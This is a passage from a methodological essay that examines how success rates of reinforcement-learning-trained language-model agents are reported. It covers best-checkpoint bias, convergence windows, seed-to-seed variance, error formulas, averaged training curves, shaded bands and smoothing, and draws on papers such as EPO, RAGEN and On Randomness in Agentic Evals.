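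Reporting the best score once made a new method for playing Atari games, CURL, look better than its predecessor. The scores reported for CURL were the highest of 10 evaluations during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) scored DER, the older method used as CURL's baseline, the same way, and DER's scores were far above those reported for CURL.

### Which checkpoints count as converged

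Averaging late checkpoints avoids the upward bias of the maximum score, provided that they aren't chosen based on their scores. An early proposal for Atari agents met this condition. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reviews the protocols then in use, including the one that the developers of the deep Q-network (DQN) adopted in 2015. They tested their agent regularly during training and re-evaluated the best version at the end. Many later papers used the same protocol.

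*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* argues that this protocol hides instability. In Centipede, the agent Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST reached a high score early in training, but its score then fell. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance was more stable. The paper proposes reporting the average score over the last k episodes of training, which gives a low score to an agent that peaks and then collapses. Its own benchmark averages the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

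For ALFWorld, Xu and colleagues use the same window for every run, from step 125 onwards. They may have chosen it after looking at the curves, but they couldn't adjust it to suit one method or one seed. On ScienceWorld, the runs levelled off at very different times, so they set a separate window for each:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Tests in all three windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70–120 | 90–120 | 90–120 | 25 |
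| GRPO+EPO | 60–80 | 80–120 | 25–120 | 34 |
| PPO | 100–120 | 105–120 | 105–120 | 13 |
| PPO+EPO | 70–120 | 60–120 | 60–120 | 37 |

The last column assumes a test every five steps, including both ends of each window. On that assumption, PPO's score is based on about a third as many tests as PPO+EPO's, so the scores also differ in precision. Four or five tests at the end of a run are also weak evidence that performance has levelled off. If PPO was still improving when training stopped at step 120, a longer run might have reached a higher converged score.

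These windows don't all favour EPO. PPO's begin very late, which probably raises its score by leaving out its weaker earlier checkpoints. The first GRPO+EPO window stands out because it ends at step 80, although training continued to step 120. A score meant to describe performance after convergence should include those last 40 steps, unless there is a reason to discard them that applies to every run.

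Suppose a run averages 85 per cent from step 60 to step 80 and 65 per cent from step 85 to step 120. Cutting the window off at step 80 leaves five tests and gives a score of 85. The full period contains 13 tests and gives (5 × 85 + 8 × 65)/13 = 72.7. In an average of three runs, cutting this one short would add about 4 points to the method's converged score. There is no evidence that the actual run declined after step 80, but the published score doesn't rule it out.

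Four points would matter for a close comparison, but not for EPO's largest reported gain. On ScienceWorld's seen tasks, the converged score of PPO+EPO is 152.1 per cent higher than PPO's, or about 2.5 times as high. Since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, PPO's converged score must be below 40 per cent. This is consistent with the training curves, where PPO+EPO approaches 100 per cent while the baselines hardly exceed 40 per cent even after 100 steps. Moving the windows could change the size of this gain but is unlikely to reverse it.

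The comparison with rival methods is less clear. Xu and colleagues took their figures for GiGPO and RLVMR, another agent-training method, from the paper that introduced RLVMR. Each of these methods has a single score, not separate best and converged scores. Xu and colleagues then say that a 152.1 per cent improvement significantly outperforms GiGPO at 53.4 per cent and RLVMR at 67.2 per cent, but the first number is a relative gain over PPO and the other two are success rates.

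Expressed the same way, GiGPO's 53.4 per cent would be a relative gain of at least 35 per cent over this PPO baseline. PPO+EPO would still be ahead, with a success rate close to 100 per cent, but its lead over RLVMR would be roughly 30 points, and even that assumes the two papers used comparable tests. Comparing a copied score with a best score from new runs would also be misleading, because the choice of checkpoint could account for 10 points or more of the best score.

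### Choosing a checkpoint to use

There is a reasonable case for caring about the best checkpoint, because someone who trains an agent in order to use it can save every checkpoint and keep whichever works best. If performance rises and then falls, nobody would choose the late checkpoints, so the relevant number is the success rate of the chosen checkpoint rather than the late average. However, the test used to choose that checkpoint can't measure its success rate fairly.

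The earlier example of an unstable agent shows the size of each effect. Three checkpoints had a true rate of 60 per cent and three had a true rate of 85 per cent, with 16 episodes per test. Picking the highest result selects one of the better checkpoints about 98 per cent of the time, so the chosen agent has an expected true rate of about 84 per cent. That is 12 points above the average checkpoint, which is a real benefit of selection. The expected best score is 92 per cent, and the 8 points above the chosen agent's expected true rate are luck that would disappear on a new test.

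Choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another avoids the upward bias, because the reported results played no part in the choice. The second test need not take much computation. A run of 134 episodes would measure the chosen ALFWorld agent's score with a standard error of about 4 points, and Feng and colleagues collect almost that many episodes in a single training step.

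If researchers take the best score on the seen tests and the best score on the unseen tests, the two scores may come from different checkpoints. The difference between them is then not the generalisation gap of any single agent. Researchers can avoid this by using separate validation tasks to choose one checkpoint, then running it on both the seen and unseen tests.

Some studies of language models already do this. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared the starting model and five later checkpoints on 150 development tasks, chose the one from step 100, and fixed that choice before running the final test on 945 tasks. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, generated new questions for choosing checkpoints. All checkpoints of a given model answered the same questions, none of which appeared in the final benchmarks.

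Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report several kinds of checkpoint side by side in *PARETORSI-GYM*. In their experiment, an AI agent searches for training data to improve a smaller language model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. The model is trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but the problem of choosing a checkpoint is the same. After each of five rounds, the agent sees the model's scores on a set of proxy benchmarks. The researchers then score the models on test items the agent never saw.

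"Final" is the model after the last round. "Proxy Best" is the model with the highest average proxy score. "Domain Best" takes the highest score on the held-out items separately for each subject, so its five numbers can come from five different models. For Qwen3-4B-Base with data selected by Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, the averages over the five subjects are:

| Checkpoint | Average held-out score | Change from the starting model |
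|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.2% | |
| Final | 44.5% | −0.7 points |
| Proxy Best | 46.9% | +1.7 points |
| Domain Best | 48.0% | +2.8 points |

The choice of checkpoint decides whether the agent appears to have improved the model at all. "Final" is the model after five rounds of work, and "Proxy Best" is the one a sensible user would keep. Both give fair measurements because neither choice used the held-out scores. "Domain Best" takes a maximum over the results it reports, which is the same flaw as in the best scores on ALFWorld, and Wang, Wu and colleagues note that nobody could deploy it. In seven of their nine combinations of agent and model, the proxy-best round was not the last.

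The same reasoning applies to whole runs. Some researchers have justified reporting the best run on the grounds that a developer might train an agent ten times and keep the best one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues that training ten times and keeping the best is a different method from training once. The best of ten runs is a single result of that method, so measuring how well it works would take several sets of ten runs. A fair comparison would also give the rival method ten attempts.

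Using validation tasks to choose a checkpoint keeps the reported score fair but doesn't guarantee a good checkpoint. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several selection rules for small models trained on mathematics. Keeping the last checkpoint gave the best result in only 2 of 12 cases. Choosing by validation reward did no better overall, and for one of the training datasets it was best in none of the 12. The study's own rule was best in 6 of 12 cases for models trained on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

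*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion about whether selecting a checkpoint helps. In supervised training on mathematics, larger validation sets led to better choices, but the study could not establish that the chosen checkpoints were better than the final one. Gains also looked larger when researchers measured them on the items they had used to choose a checkpoint. The paper recommends fixing the choice before the independent test and reporting the chosen checkpoint's advantage over the final one as a separate number.

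## Why repeated training runs differ, and by how much

Even a fairly chosen checkpoint comes from one training run, and a second run with the same settings would produce a different agent. Henderson and colleagues had shown by 2018 that earlier deep reinforcement learning was highly sensitive to the random seed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and notes that papers on tool-calling agents still typically report a single run. How much this matters depends on how much results vary between repeated runs, and on how much of that variation comes from testing rather than training.

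### Sources of variation

| Source | What changes | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled words | The agent's choices on the same task | More attempts per task |
| Test tasks | Which tasks the test happens to include | More distinct tasks |
| Checkpoint | The model's parameters from one step to the next | More checkpoints per run |
| Training seed | Task order, sampled training episodes, starting values of any new parameters | More training runs |
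| Hardware and inference software | Rounding in the arithmetic | Repeating the test or the run |
| Tuning | Learning rate, prompt, code and similar choices | Nothing, if every run shares them |

Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, improve an agent's prompts without training the model and test the agent in a small grid world. Their tests separate variation between tasks from variation in word sampling. Each of 20 environment seeds fixes a mission, and they run each mission with six inference seeds, which control the sampling of words. This gives 120 episodes but only 20 distinct tasks.

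Fixing the inference seed didn't make the agent's output fully repeatable. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. The difference usually has no effect, but if two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model writes, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that changed text. Training software collects its episodes in the same way, so two training runs with the same seed can also diverge.

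The effect of tuning is easy to miss because runs with different seeds share the same prompt and format, so it doesn't show up as a spread between them. Liu, Qian and colleagues tested fixed models on conversations with several turns, changing only how the earlier turns were presented. Scores were about 6 to 8 per cent higher with the model's own chat format than with one long block of text. For one model, adding a few instructions to the prompt helped about as much as reinforcement learning typically does.

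### The error in an averaged score

Suppose that researchers train S runs, test C checkpoints in each, and use N episodes per test. Each run has its own underlying success rate, which varies between runs with standard deviation σ_seed. Each checkpoint varies around its run's rate with standard deviation σ_ckpt. The variance of the reported average is then

variance = σ_seed²/S + σ_ckpt²/(S × C) + p(1 − p)/(S × C × N)

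For the ALFWorld scores of Xu and colleagues, S = 3, C = 6, N is probably 16, and p is about 0.72. If σ_seed is 5 points and the checkpoints of a run don't differ, the first term is 0.05²/3 = 0.00083 and the last is 0.2016/288 = 0.00070. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. Adding test episodes shrinks only the last term, so the standard error can't fall below about 2.9 points however many are added. The standard error of 2.6 points given earlier for these scores included only the last term.

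| Runs | Tests per run | Episodes per test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 6.8 points |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 6 | 134 | 3.0 points |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 3.3 points |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 2.8 points |

The second and fourth rows both use 288 test episodes in total. Spreading them over six training runs instead of three lowers the error but doubles the training, which takes far more computation than testing.

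Measured scores also vary more between repeated runs than the agents' true performance does. With 96 test episodes per run, sampling alone gives each run's average a standard error of 4.6 points, so the scores of three equally good agents could easily differ enough to look like a seed effect. If σ_seed is 5 points, the expected standard deviation of the measured scores is 6.8 points.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Repeated runs usually share a starting model, training tasks and tuned settings, so their spread measures only how much results vary when those stay the same.

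It also assumes that checkpoints within a run vary independently, which is doubtful because a model changes little in five training steps. If every pair of checkpoints has correlation ρ, the second term grows by a factor of 1 + (C − 1)ρ. With six checkpoints and ρ = 0.5, that factor is 3.5, so the six checkpoints reduce this part of the error only as much as 1.7 independent ones would. The unstable agent described earlier, with three checkpoints at 60 per cent and three at 85, has a σ_ckpt of 12.5 points. This variation would raise the total error from 3.9 to 4.9 points if the checkpoints were independent, and to 6.8 points at ρ = 0.5.

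Finally, the last term assumes new tasks in every test. If all tests reuse the same N tasks, more runs and checkpoints can't average out the luck in choosing them. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of completing task i. Then p(1 − p) is the sum of W, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and V, the variance of pᵢ between tasks. With fixed tasks, the last term becomes

W/(S × C × N) + V/N

If W and V each make up half of p(1 − p), and the same tasks are hard for every run, the total error in the ALFWorld example rises from 3.9 to almost 9 points. This is the error in estimating success on tasks in general. Two methods tested on the same 16 tasks share much of this error, so it partly cancels when researchers compare the methods.

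### How small differences grow in training

An agent that rarely succeeds at first depends heavily on luck in its first few batches. Suppose it completes 1 per cent of its attempts and collects 128 episodes per training step, eight on each of 16 tasks. The chance of no successes in the first batch is 0.99¹²⁸, or 28 per cent, and the chance of three or more is 14 per cent. Two runs of the same model can therefore begin training with quite different numbers of successes to learn from.

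Chance also partly determines what the agent learns from a rare success, because GRPO gives every action in the episode the same credit. One run might reinforce a needless search of the fridge, while another might reinforce going straight to the countertop.

After each update, the changed agent generates the next batch of episodes, so a run that has learned a useful habit collects more successes, and one that has learned a poor habit collects more episodes that contain it. Supervised training on a fixed set of demonstrations does not have this feedback loop, because every run sees the same examples, though perhaps in a different order.

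GRPO learns nothing from groups with uniform rewards, which widens the gap between runs further. At a success rate of 1 per cent, about 1.2 of the 16 groups in a batch contain both a success and a failure, compared with about 9.1 at 10 per cent. A run that reaches 10 per cent early therefore learns from more than seven times as many groups per step as a run still at 1 per cent. The advantage shrinks at high success rates. At 95 per cent, only about 5.4 groups are informative, which gives slower runs a chance to catch up. These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu, Qian and colleagues, only around 20 per cent of the training prompts gave a learning signal.

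Long tasks magnify small differences in skill. If a task requires 30 correct decisions in a row, an agent that gets each decision right 97 per cent of the time completes the task 40 per cent of the time, and one that gets each right 98 per cent of the time completes it 55 per cent of the time. On a task with one decision, the same two agents would differ by one percentage point. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the true effect is probably smaller.

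This account fits the ScienceWorld runs of Xu and colleagues, which levelled off at widely different times. The researchers started reinforcement learning from a general instruction-following model without first training it on demonstrations. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to find the place on a screen that an instruction refers to, shows how much the starting point can matter. When it applied GRPO directly to a base model with 2 billion parameters, badly formatted answers dominated the early rewards and accuracy never passed 30 per cent.

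### Collapse in RAGEN

A run can also learn a task and then lose the ability. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three toy environments. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with uncertain payoffs. Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle, and in Frozen Lake the agent crosses ice that can send it in the wrong direction. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model in WebShop, the simulated online shop.

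In Bandit and Sokoban, both PPO and GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, with GRPO collapsing earlier. In Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers from early and late in the Bandit runs. The early answers contained varied reasoning about what the options' names might imply, while the late ones repeated a fixed phrasing. They call this the "Echo Trap", in which training keeps rewarding a few patterns that worked, so the model writes more of them and its new training data then contains little else.

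Changes in the rewards and gradients may be early signs that a run is failing. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the standard deviation of the rewards fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward stayed up until step 90. The gradient, the size of the proposed parameter change, spiked around step 90 in Frozen Lake, 110 in Sokoban and 170 in Bandit. After such spikes, the runs were unlikely to recover.

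A falling reward spread is an ambiguous warning, however, because the spread goes to zero both when the agent always fails and when it always succeeds. In Frozen Lake, it dropped while performance was near its best. In Sokoban with PPO, the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10, so the spread did not drop early enough to warn of the decline.

An intervention by Wang and colleagues provides better evidence. They ranked the training prompts by how much the rewards varied between attempts, and trained only on the most variable ones. For PPO in Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75 per cent delayed collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50 per cent prevented it during the experiment. Filtering helped GRPO less. These results support the idea that prompts with nearly uniform outcomes contribute to instability, but filtering also changes the difficulty of the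 training tasks and the number of episodes in each update.

Training collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn, and both algorithms succeeded on WebShop, which has several, so the experiments don't show that having many turns causes collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that WebShop was easier because the model already knew a lot about shopping and started with high rewards. But the WebShop runs also used a model six times as large, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

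Collapse can make the spread between runs very large. If a third of runs have fallen to 20 per cent by a given step and the rest are still at 80, the average is 60 per cent, but no run is near it. The standard deviation between runs is the 60-point gap multiplied by √(1/3 × 2/3), or about 28 points.

### Entropy as an explanation

Xu and colleagues blame instability on swings in entropy, a measure of how random the model's next word is. If the model gives each possible word v a probability p(v), the entropy is

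H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is 0.69 when two words are equally likely, 0.33 when the split is 90–10, and 0 when one word is certain. An agent needs some randomness to discover good actions, but too much makes it abandon actions that work.

They argue that because the same parameters choose the action at every turn, training can't make the agent explore more early in an episode without also affecting its later turns. The only reward comes at the end, so nothing corrects a drift in entropy along the way, and the drift carries over from one turn to the next. When they trained an agent with PPO on ScienceWorld, entropy swung strongly and rewards hardly improved.

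EPO adds a reward for entropy and a penalty when the entropy at a word falls outside a band around the average entropy over past training steps. The band runs from κ_l to κ_r times that average, and the experiments set κ_l to 0 and κ_r to 2. Since entropy is never negative, the lower limit has no effect, and the penalty applies only to words with more than twice the average entropy. Only the entropy reward can therefore protect against too little randomness.

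Xu and colleagues also argue mathematically that limiting each turn's deviation to a band makes the total deviation grow in proportion to the number of turns, rather than with its square. For example, if every turn adds one unit of drift in the same direction, the deviations over ten turns add up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If a band limits each turn's deviation to one unit, they add up to at most 10. The proof assumes that the agent stays inside the band and that drift without a band always accumulates, but it does not show that either assumption holds in training.

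Removing the penalty lowered success rates on ScienceWorld, where agents levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent without it and 80 to 100 per cent with it. On ALFWorld, both versions of PPO ended at about 80 per cent, and the penalty mainly made learning faster. Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't essential for convergence on ALFWorld. They attribute the difference between the environments to sparser feedback in ScienceWorld, but their set-up gives a single reward at the end of the episode in both. The two experiments also used models of different sizes.

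The ScienceWorld result is good evidence that limiting entropy can help PPO and GRPO in that environment. It is much weaker evidence that shared parameters are the cause, because every version tested shares the agent's parameters across turns. A more direct test would give early and late turns separate trainable parameters and check whether the swings disappear. Sharing parameters also doesn't force entropy to be the same on every turn, because the model's input contains a different history each time. Entropy can be high when the model chooses where to look for an egg and low when it chooses what to do after reaching the microwave.

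One experiment tested this more directly by giving the entropy reward more weight in early turns than in late ones. This performed worse than equal weights, but Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the experiment. In the introduction, they report that changing the weights barely affected the entropy curves in either early or late turns, which they take as proof that the turns can't be controlled separately. In the later analysis, they report that entropy fell too fast in the late turns, which would mean that the weights did have a separate effect. In the appendix, the weight declines over the course of training rather than within an episode. Given these conflicts, we can't tell from this experiment whether shared parameters are to blame.

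### How far repeated tests differ

Repeated tests of an unchanged agent give a lower limit for the differences researchers should expect between training runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software. They connected each model to its tools through two programs and tested each pairing at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts.

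The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4 per cent, with single runs between 28.8 and 32.4. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where the model should always pick its most probable word. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent in one set-up. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

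For DeepSWE-preview, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point. The variance formula p(1 − p)/N gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points for 500 new tasks, but these runs all used the same tasks, so only W, the within-task part of the variance, contributed. With the other tool program, the same model averaged 34.4 per cent. It solved 52.9 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5 per cent all five times. If every task had been equally hard, those figures would have been about 88 and 0.5 per cent. Much of p(1 − p) therefore came from differences between tasks, which don't add to the spread between runs on the same tasks.

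Liu, Qian and colleagues repeated tool-calling tests with ten seeds on five fixed models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Scores on single-turn tasks were largely stable, while scores on multi-turn tasks deviated by up to about 3 per cent. They explain that an early difference changes the later calls and the course of the conversation, which is also the explanation given for long tasks in training.

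*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares repeated tests with repeated training for an agent with 8 billion parameters. Two tests of one checkpoint differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Three nearly identical training runs, one with a different learning rate, differed by about 1.6 points on in-distribution tests and 2.0 on out-of-distribution tests. These differences are small enough that testing noise could account for much of them.

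### How far repeated training runs differ

Reported spreads between training seeds range from under half a point to several points. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trains models on single-turn mathematics problems and averages 32 answers per problem over six benchmarks. WinDOM starts its three runs from the same checkpoint and uses deterministic tests, so differences between the runs come from training alone. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains a 35-billion-parameter agent to develop machine-learning models and tests the final checkpoint of every run, without selecting among them.

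In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to answer difficult questions by searching and combining sources. They used three seeds for each of six training set-ups and tested on 150, 103 and 100 tasks from three benchmarks. The standard deviations are below 1.6 points, as they report, only for the two versions of their own agent, and range from 1.3 to 3.0 points for the other four set-ups.

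A supervised experiment produced the largest spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They ran the training three times, changing only the order of the data and the starting values of the added parameters, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent.

| Source | Type of training | Standard deviation over three seeds |
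|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Reinforcement learning, single-turn mathematics | 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| *WinDOM* | Reinforcement learning, finding places on a screen | At most about 0.5 points (from ranges of 0.4 to 0.9) |
| *MLToolBench* | Reinforcement learning, multi-turn agent | 0.6 to 1.0 points |
| Liu, Sun and Tan | Reinforcement learning, multi-turn agent | 1.0 to 3.0 points |
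| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised learning, reasoning in Greek | 4.4 points |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, apparently comparing the 7.7-point range of their three scores with a sampling margin of ±3.4 points. If that margin is a 95 per cent interval, the sampling standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs is then about 2.5 times the sampling standard error, and the variance between runs is more than six times the sampling variance.

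Much of the spread among the three runs came from one bad run. It left out the requested answer line on 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two, and did much worse on logic. Yet all three runs almost always reasoned in Greek. Repeated runs of the same training can therefore agree closely on one measure but not on another.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives another example from competition mathematics. Three GRPO runs scored 8.4, 7.6 and 8.7 per cent when each answer counted separately, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When a problem counted as solved if any of 256 answers was correct, the same three runs scored 43.3, 47.8 and 44.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

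The small spreads in the table are weak evidence of how much results vary for agents that begin with almost no successes. MLToolBench and WinDOM begin reinforcement learning after supervised training, and Liu, Sun and Tan's agent could already answer 40 per cent of the questions on its training benchmark. That agent's training also lasted only 21 updates, compared with 150 steps in the ALFWorld experiments. If luck in the first successes causes much of the variation between runs, these set-ups avoid the conditions in which runs would vary most.

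Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their measured standard deviation of 4.4.

Combining several set-ups narrows the interval. On the 150-task benchmark, the six set-ups of Liu, Sun and Tan have a pooled standard deviation of 1.7 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.8 if the true spread is the same for all six. This barely overlaps with the interval for the Greek experiment, so the two spreads probably differ. In an average of three runs, a seed standard deviation of 0.5 points contributes a standard error of 0.3 points, while one of 4.4 points contributes 2.5. Researchers therefore can't safely borrow a figure from another model or task, and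 have to measure the spread by repeating their own training.

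## What an averaged training curve shows and hides

Papers on trained agents usually plot success rates against training steps as well as listing scores in a table. An averaged curve combines several runs. If ŝ(r, t) is the measured success rate of run r at checkpoint t, and there are R runs, the height of the curve at t is

m(t) = (1/R) Σᵣ ŝ(r, t)

Xu and colleagues argue that final scores alone can mislead because reinforcement learning results vary so much, and that averaged curves make comparisons more robust.

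### The argument for averaged curves

The argument starts from the fact that final scores are noisy. In the earlier example of three ALFWorld runs, where the standard deviation between seeds was 5 points, averaging only the last checkpoint of each run would give a standard error of 7.1 points.

A curve also uses many checkpoints instead of one, which reduces the standard error once performance has levelled off. In that example, it was 3.9 points with six late checkpoints per run.

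The last premise, that averaging over runs cancels luck, is only partly true. A curve with 30 plotted points still comes from three independent training runs, so the 2.9 points of error due to the seeds remain. Averaging isn't an advantage of curves either, since a table of final scores can average over the same three runs.

Neighbouring points on a curve also depend on each other. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) found that the training curves of Atari agents behave more like an accumulation of random shocks than like fluctuations around a fixed trend. A lucky update at step 40 could lift a run for the rest of its training, so a method that leads at 20 checkpoints in a row may owe its whole lead to one such update.

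Curves do show how fast a method learns, which final scores leave out. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained agents with 50 seeds in two small simulated worlds. In one, an agent has to visit certain places in the right order before a patient can recover. Their agent, TCIRL, guesses the hidden rule and revises its guess when the evidence contradicts it. (It is not a language model.)

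One version of TCIRL kept what it had learned after each revision, and another started over. Their final scores were almost identical, 83.6 and 83.5 out of 100. But over the first 100,000 of 500,000 training steps, the version that kept what it had learned scored 15.5 points higher on average.

### Three sudden jumps that look like a gradual climb

Suppose that three runs each jump from a success rate of 0 to 0.9, at steps 40, 80 and 120:

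| Training step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 79 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 80 to 119 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| From 120 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average success rate is 0.3 or 0.6 for 80 steps, although no run ever has either rate. With some smoothing, the averaged curve climbs gradually. After 100 steps, two of the three runs have produced an agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks, and the third has produced one that completes none. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that 100 steps of training produce an agent that completes 60 per cent.

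Three runs that all rose to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at those steps would have the same averaged curve. For the sudden learners, averaging the steps at which they jump is more informative. The mean is step 80, with a standard deviation of 40 steps.

Real runs can differ this much in timing. On ScienceWorld, Xu and colleagues' three GRPO+EPO runs levelled off at steps 60, 80 and 25, a standard deviation of 28 steps.

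Averaging can also make two quantities seem more closely linked than they are in individual runs. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) plotted entropy and accuracy averaged over 12 runs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy levelled off as entropy fell, which many researchers take as a sign that low entropy stops learning. Jia, Zhou and colleagues warn that averaging can make a weak or inconsistent trend look robust, and that individual runs can look very different.

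They then tested the causal claim by rewarding entropy for the first 500 training steps and removing the reward for the next 500. Entropy rose, but accuracy didn't settle at a higher level than in ordinary training. Each condition had only one run, so this is weak evidence about the final level. The experiment still tests the cause more directly than an averaged plot, where any two quantities that change during training will appear related.

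### One failed run and three kinds of shaded band

Now suppose that three runs end at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. Their average is 0.65, which again describes none of them. Plots usually add a shaded band around the average, and its meaning depends on which of three quantities the researchers chose:

| Band around the average | Half-width | Range in this example |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation, s | 0.52 | 0.13 to 1.17 |
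| One standard error, s/√3 | 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.95 |
| 95 per cent t-interval, 4.30 × s/√3 | 1.29 | −0.64 to 1.94 |

The standard deviation describes how much the runs differ, and the standard error describes how far their average is likely to be from the average of many more runs. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around the runs' average, calculated so that it would contain the true average in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. With three runs, the interval is wide, extending 4.30 standard errors to each side, because three results give a poor estimate of the spread.

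The t-interval is more than twice as wide as the 0-to-1 scale. It includes impossible values because the method assumes that scores are normally distributed, which poorly describes runs that either succeed or fail. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that we can learn very little about the average from three runs this far apart.

The failed run, at 0.05, lies outside both of the narrower bands. This happens whenever a minority of runs fail together. If a share f of the runs fails and scores d lower than the rest, the failed runs lie (1 − f)d below the average. The standard deviation is d√(f(1 − f)), which is smaller than (1 − f)d whenever f is below one half.

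In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30 per cent of the runs failed, and those runs fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the averaged curve. No individual run followed the averaged curve or either edge of the band.

A standard-error band is even worse at showing how runs differ, because it shrinks as researchers add runs. With 100 runs split in the same proportions as the example, the band would extend only 0.04 to each side of 0.65. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends confidence intervals for readers who care about the average, and tolerance intervals for those who care about individual agents. A tolerance interval aims to contain a stated share of all runs, such as the middle 90 per cent.

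Xu and colleagues label the shading in one of their figures as the standard error. Elsewhere they call the bands "confidence intervals" and treat tighter ones as a sign of stability. They also scale the plotted variance by 0.8 to make the plots clearer. If they mean this literally, each band extends √0.8, or 0.89, standard errors to each side, and a 95 per cent t-interval would be 4.8 times as wide. If they instead multiplied the half-width by 0.8, the t-interval would be 5.4 times as wide as the band.

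If scores are normally distributed, an unscaled standard-error band from three runs contains the true average only 58 per cent of the time, and the scaled band does so 49 or 53 per cent of the time. Bands that don't overlap in such a plot are therefore weak evidence of a difference.

### Smoothing

*Open RL Benchmark* (2024) reviews how researchers draw learning curves and finds that many smooth them and that some older papers don't specify what the curve measures. Xu and colleagues smooth "all training curves" using a running average with a window of 10. They argue that using a tool's standard setting avoids tuning the plots and keeps the comparison fair.

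The tool, W&B (Weights & Biases), records and plots training runs. Its running average replaces each point with the average of a window of points before and after it. The window's size is measured in points, not training steps, so with a test every 5 steps, a 10-point window covers about 50 steps, a third of an ALFWorld run.

The success-rate curves may not have been smoothed this much, since "training curves" may refer only to the rewards during training. W&B's current documentation also gives the default method as an exponential moving average, which gives older points less and less weight, rather than a running average. Xu and colleagues describe PPO's success rate on unseen ALFWorld tasks as frequently dropping below 0.4, and such drops would be hard to see in a curve smoothed over a third of the run.

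With three runs and 16 episodes per test, each point on the averaged curve has a sampling error of about 6.5 percentage points. Smoothing over ten points reduces this to about 2, but each smoothed point then shares nine of its ten tests with the next. A few lucky tests that appear in every window can therefore keep two curves apart for 40 steps.

A window that includes later tests also makes learning appear to start too early. In the example with three jumps, no run succeeds before step 40, but the smoothed curve starts to rise around step 20 and climbs without a pause until about step 145. An exponential average instead lags behind the change, because it uses only earlier points.

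Smoothing and averaging can almost hide a short collapse. Suppose that one of three runs drops from 0.8 to 0.2 for two tests and then recovers, while the others stay at 0.8. A ten-test moving average raises the low point of that run to 0.68, and averaging with the other two runs raises it to 0.76, so a fall of 60 percentage points appears as a dip of 4. Using the same smoothing setting for every method prevents selective tuning, as Xu and colleagues argue, but it still makes unstable methods look better relative to stable ones.

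### Reading a curve without the individual runs

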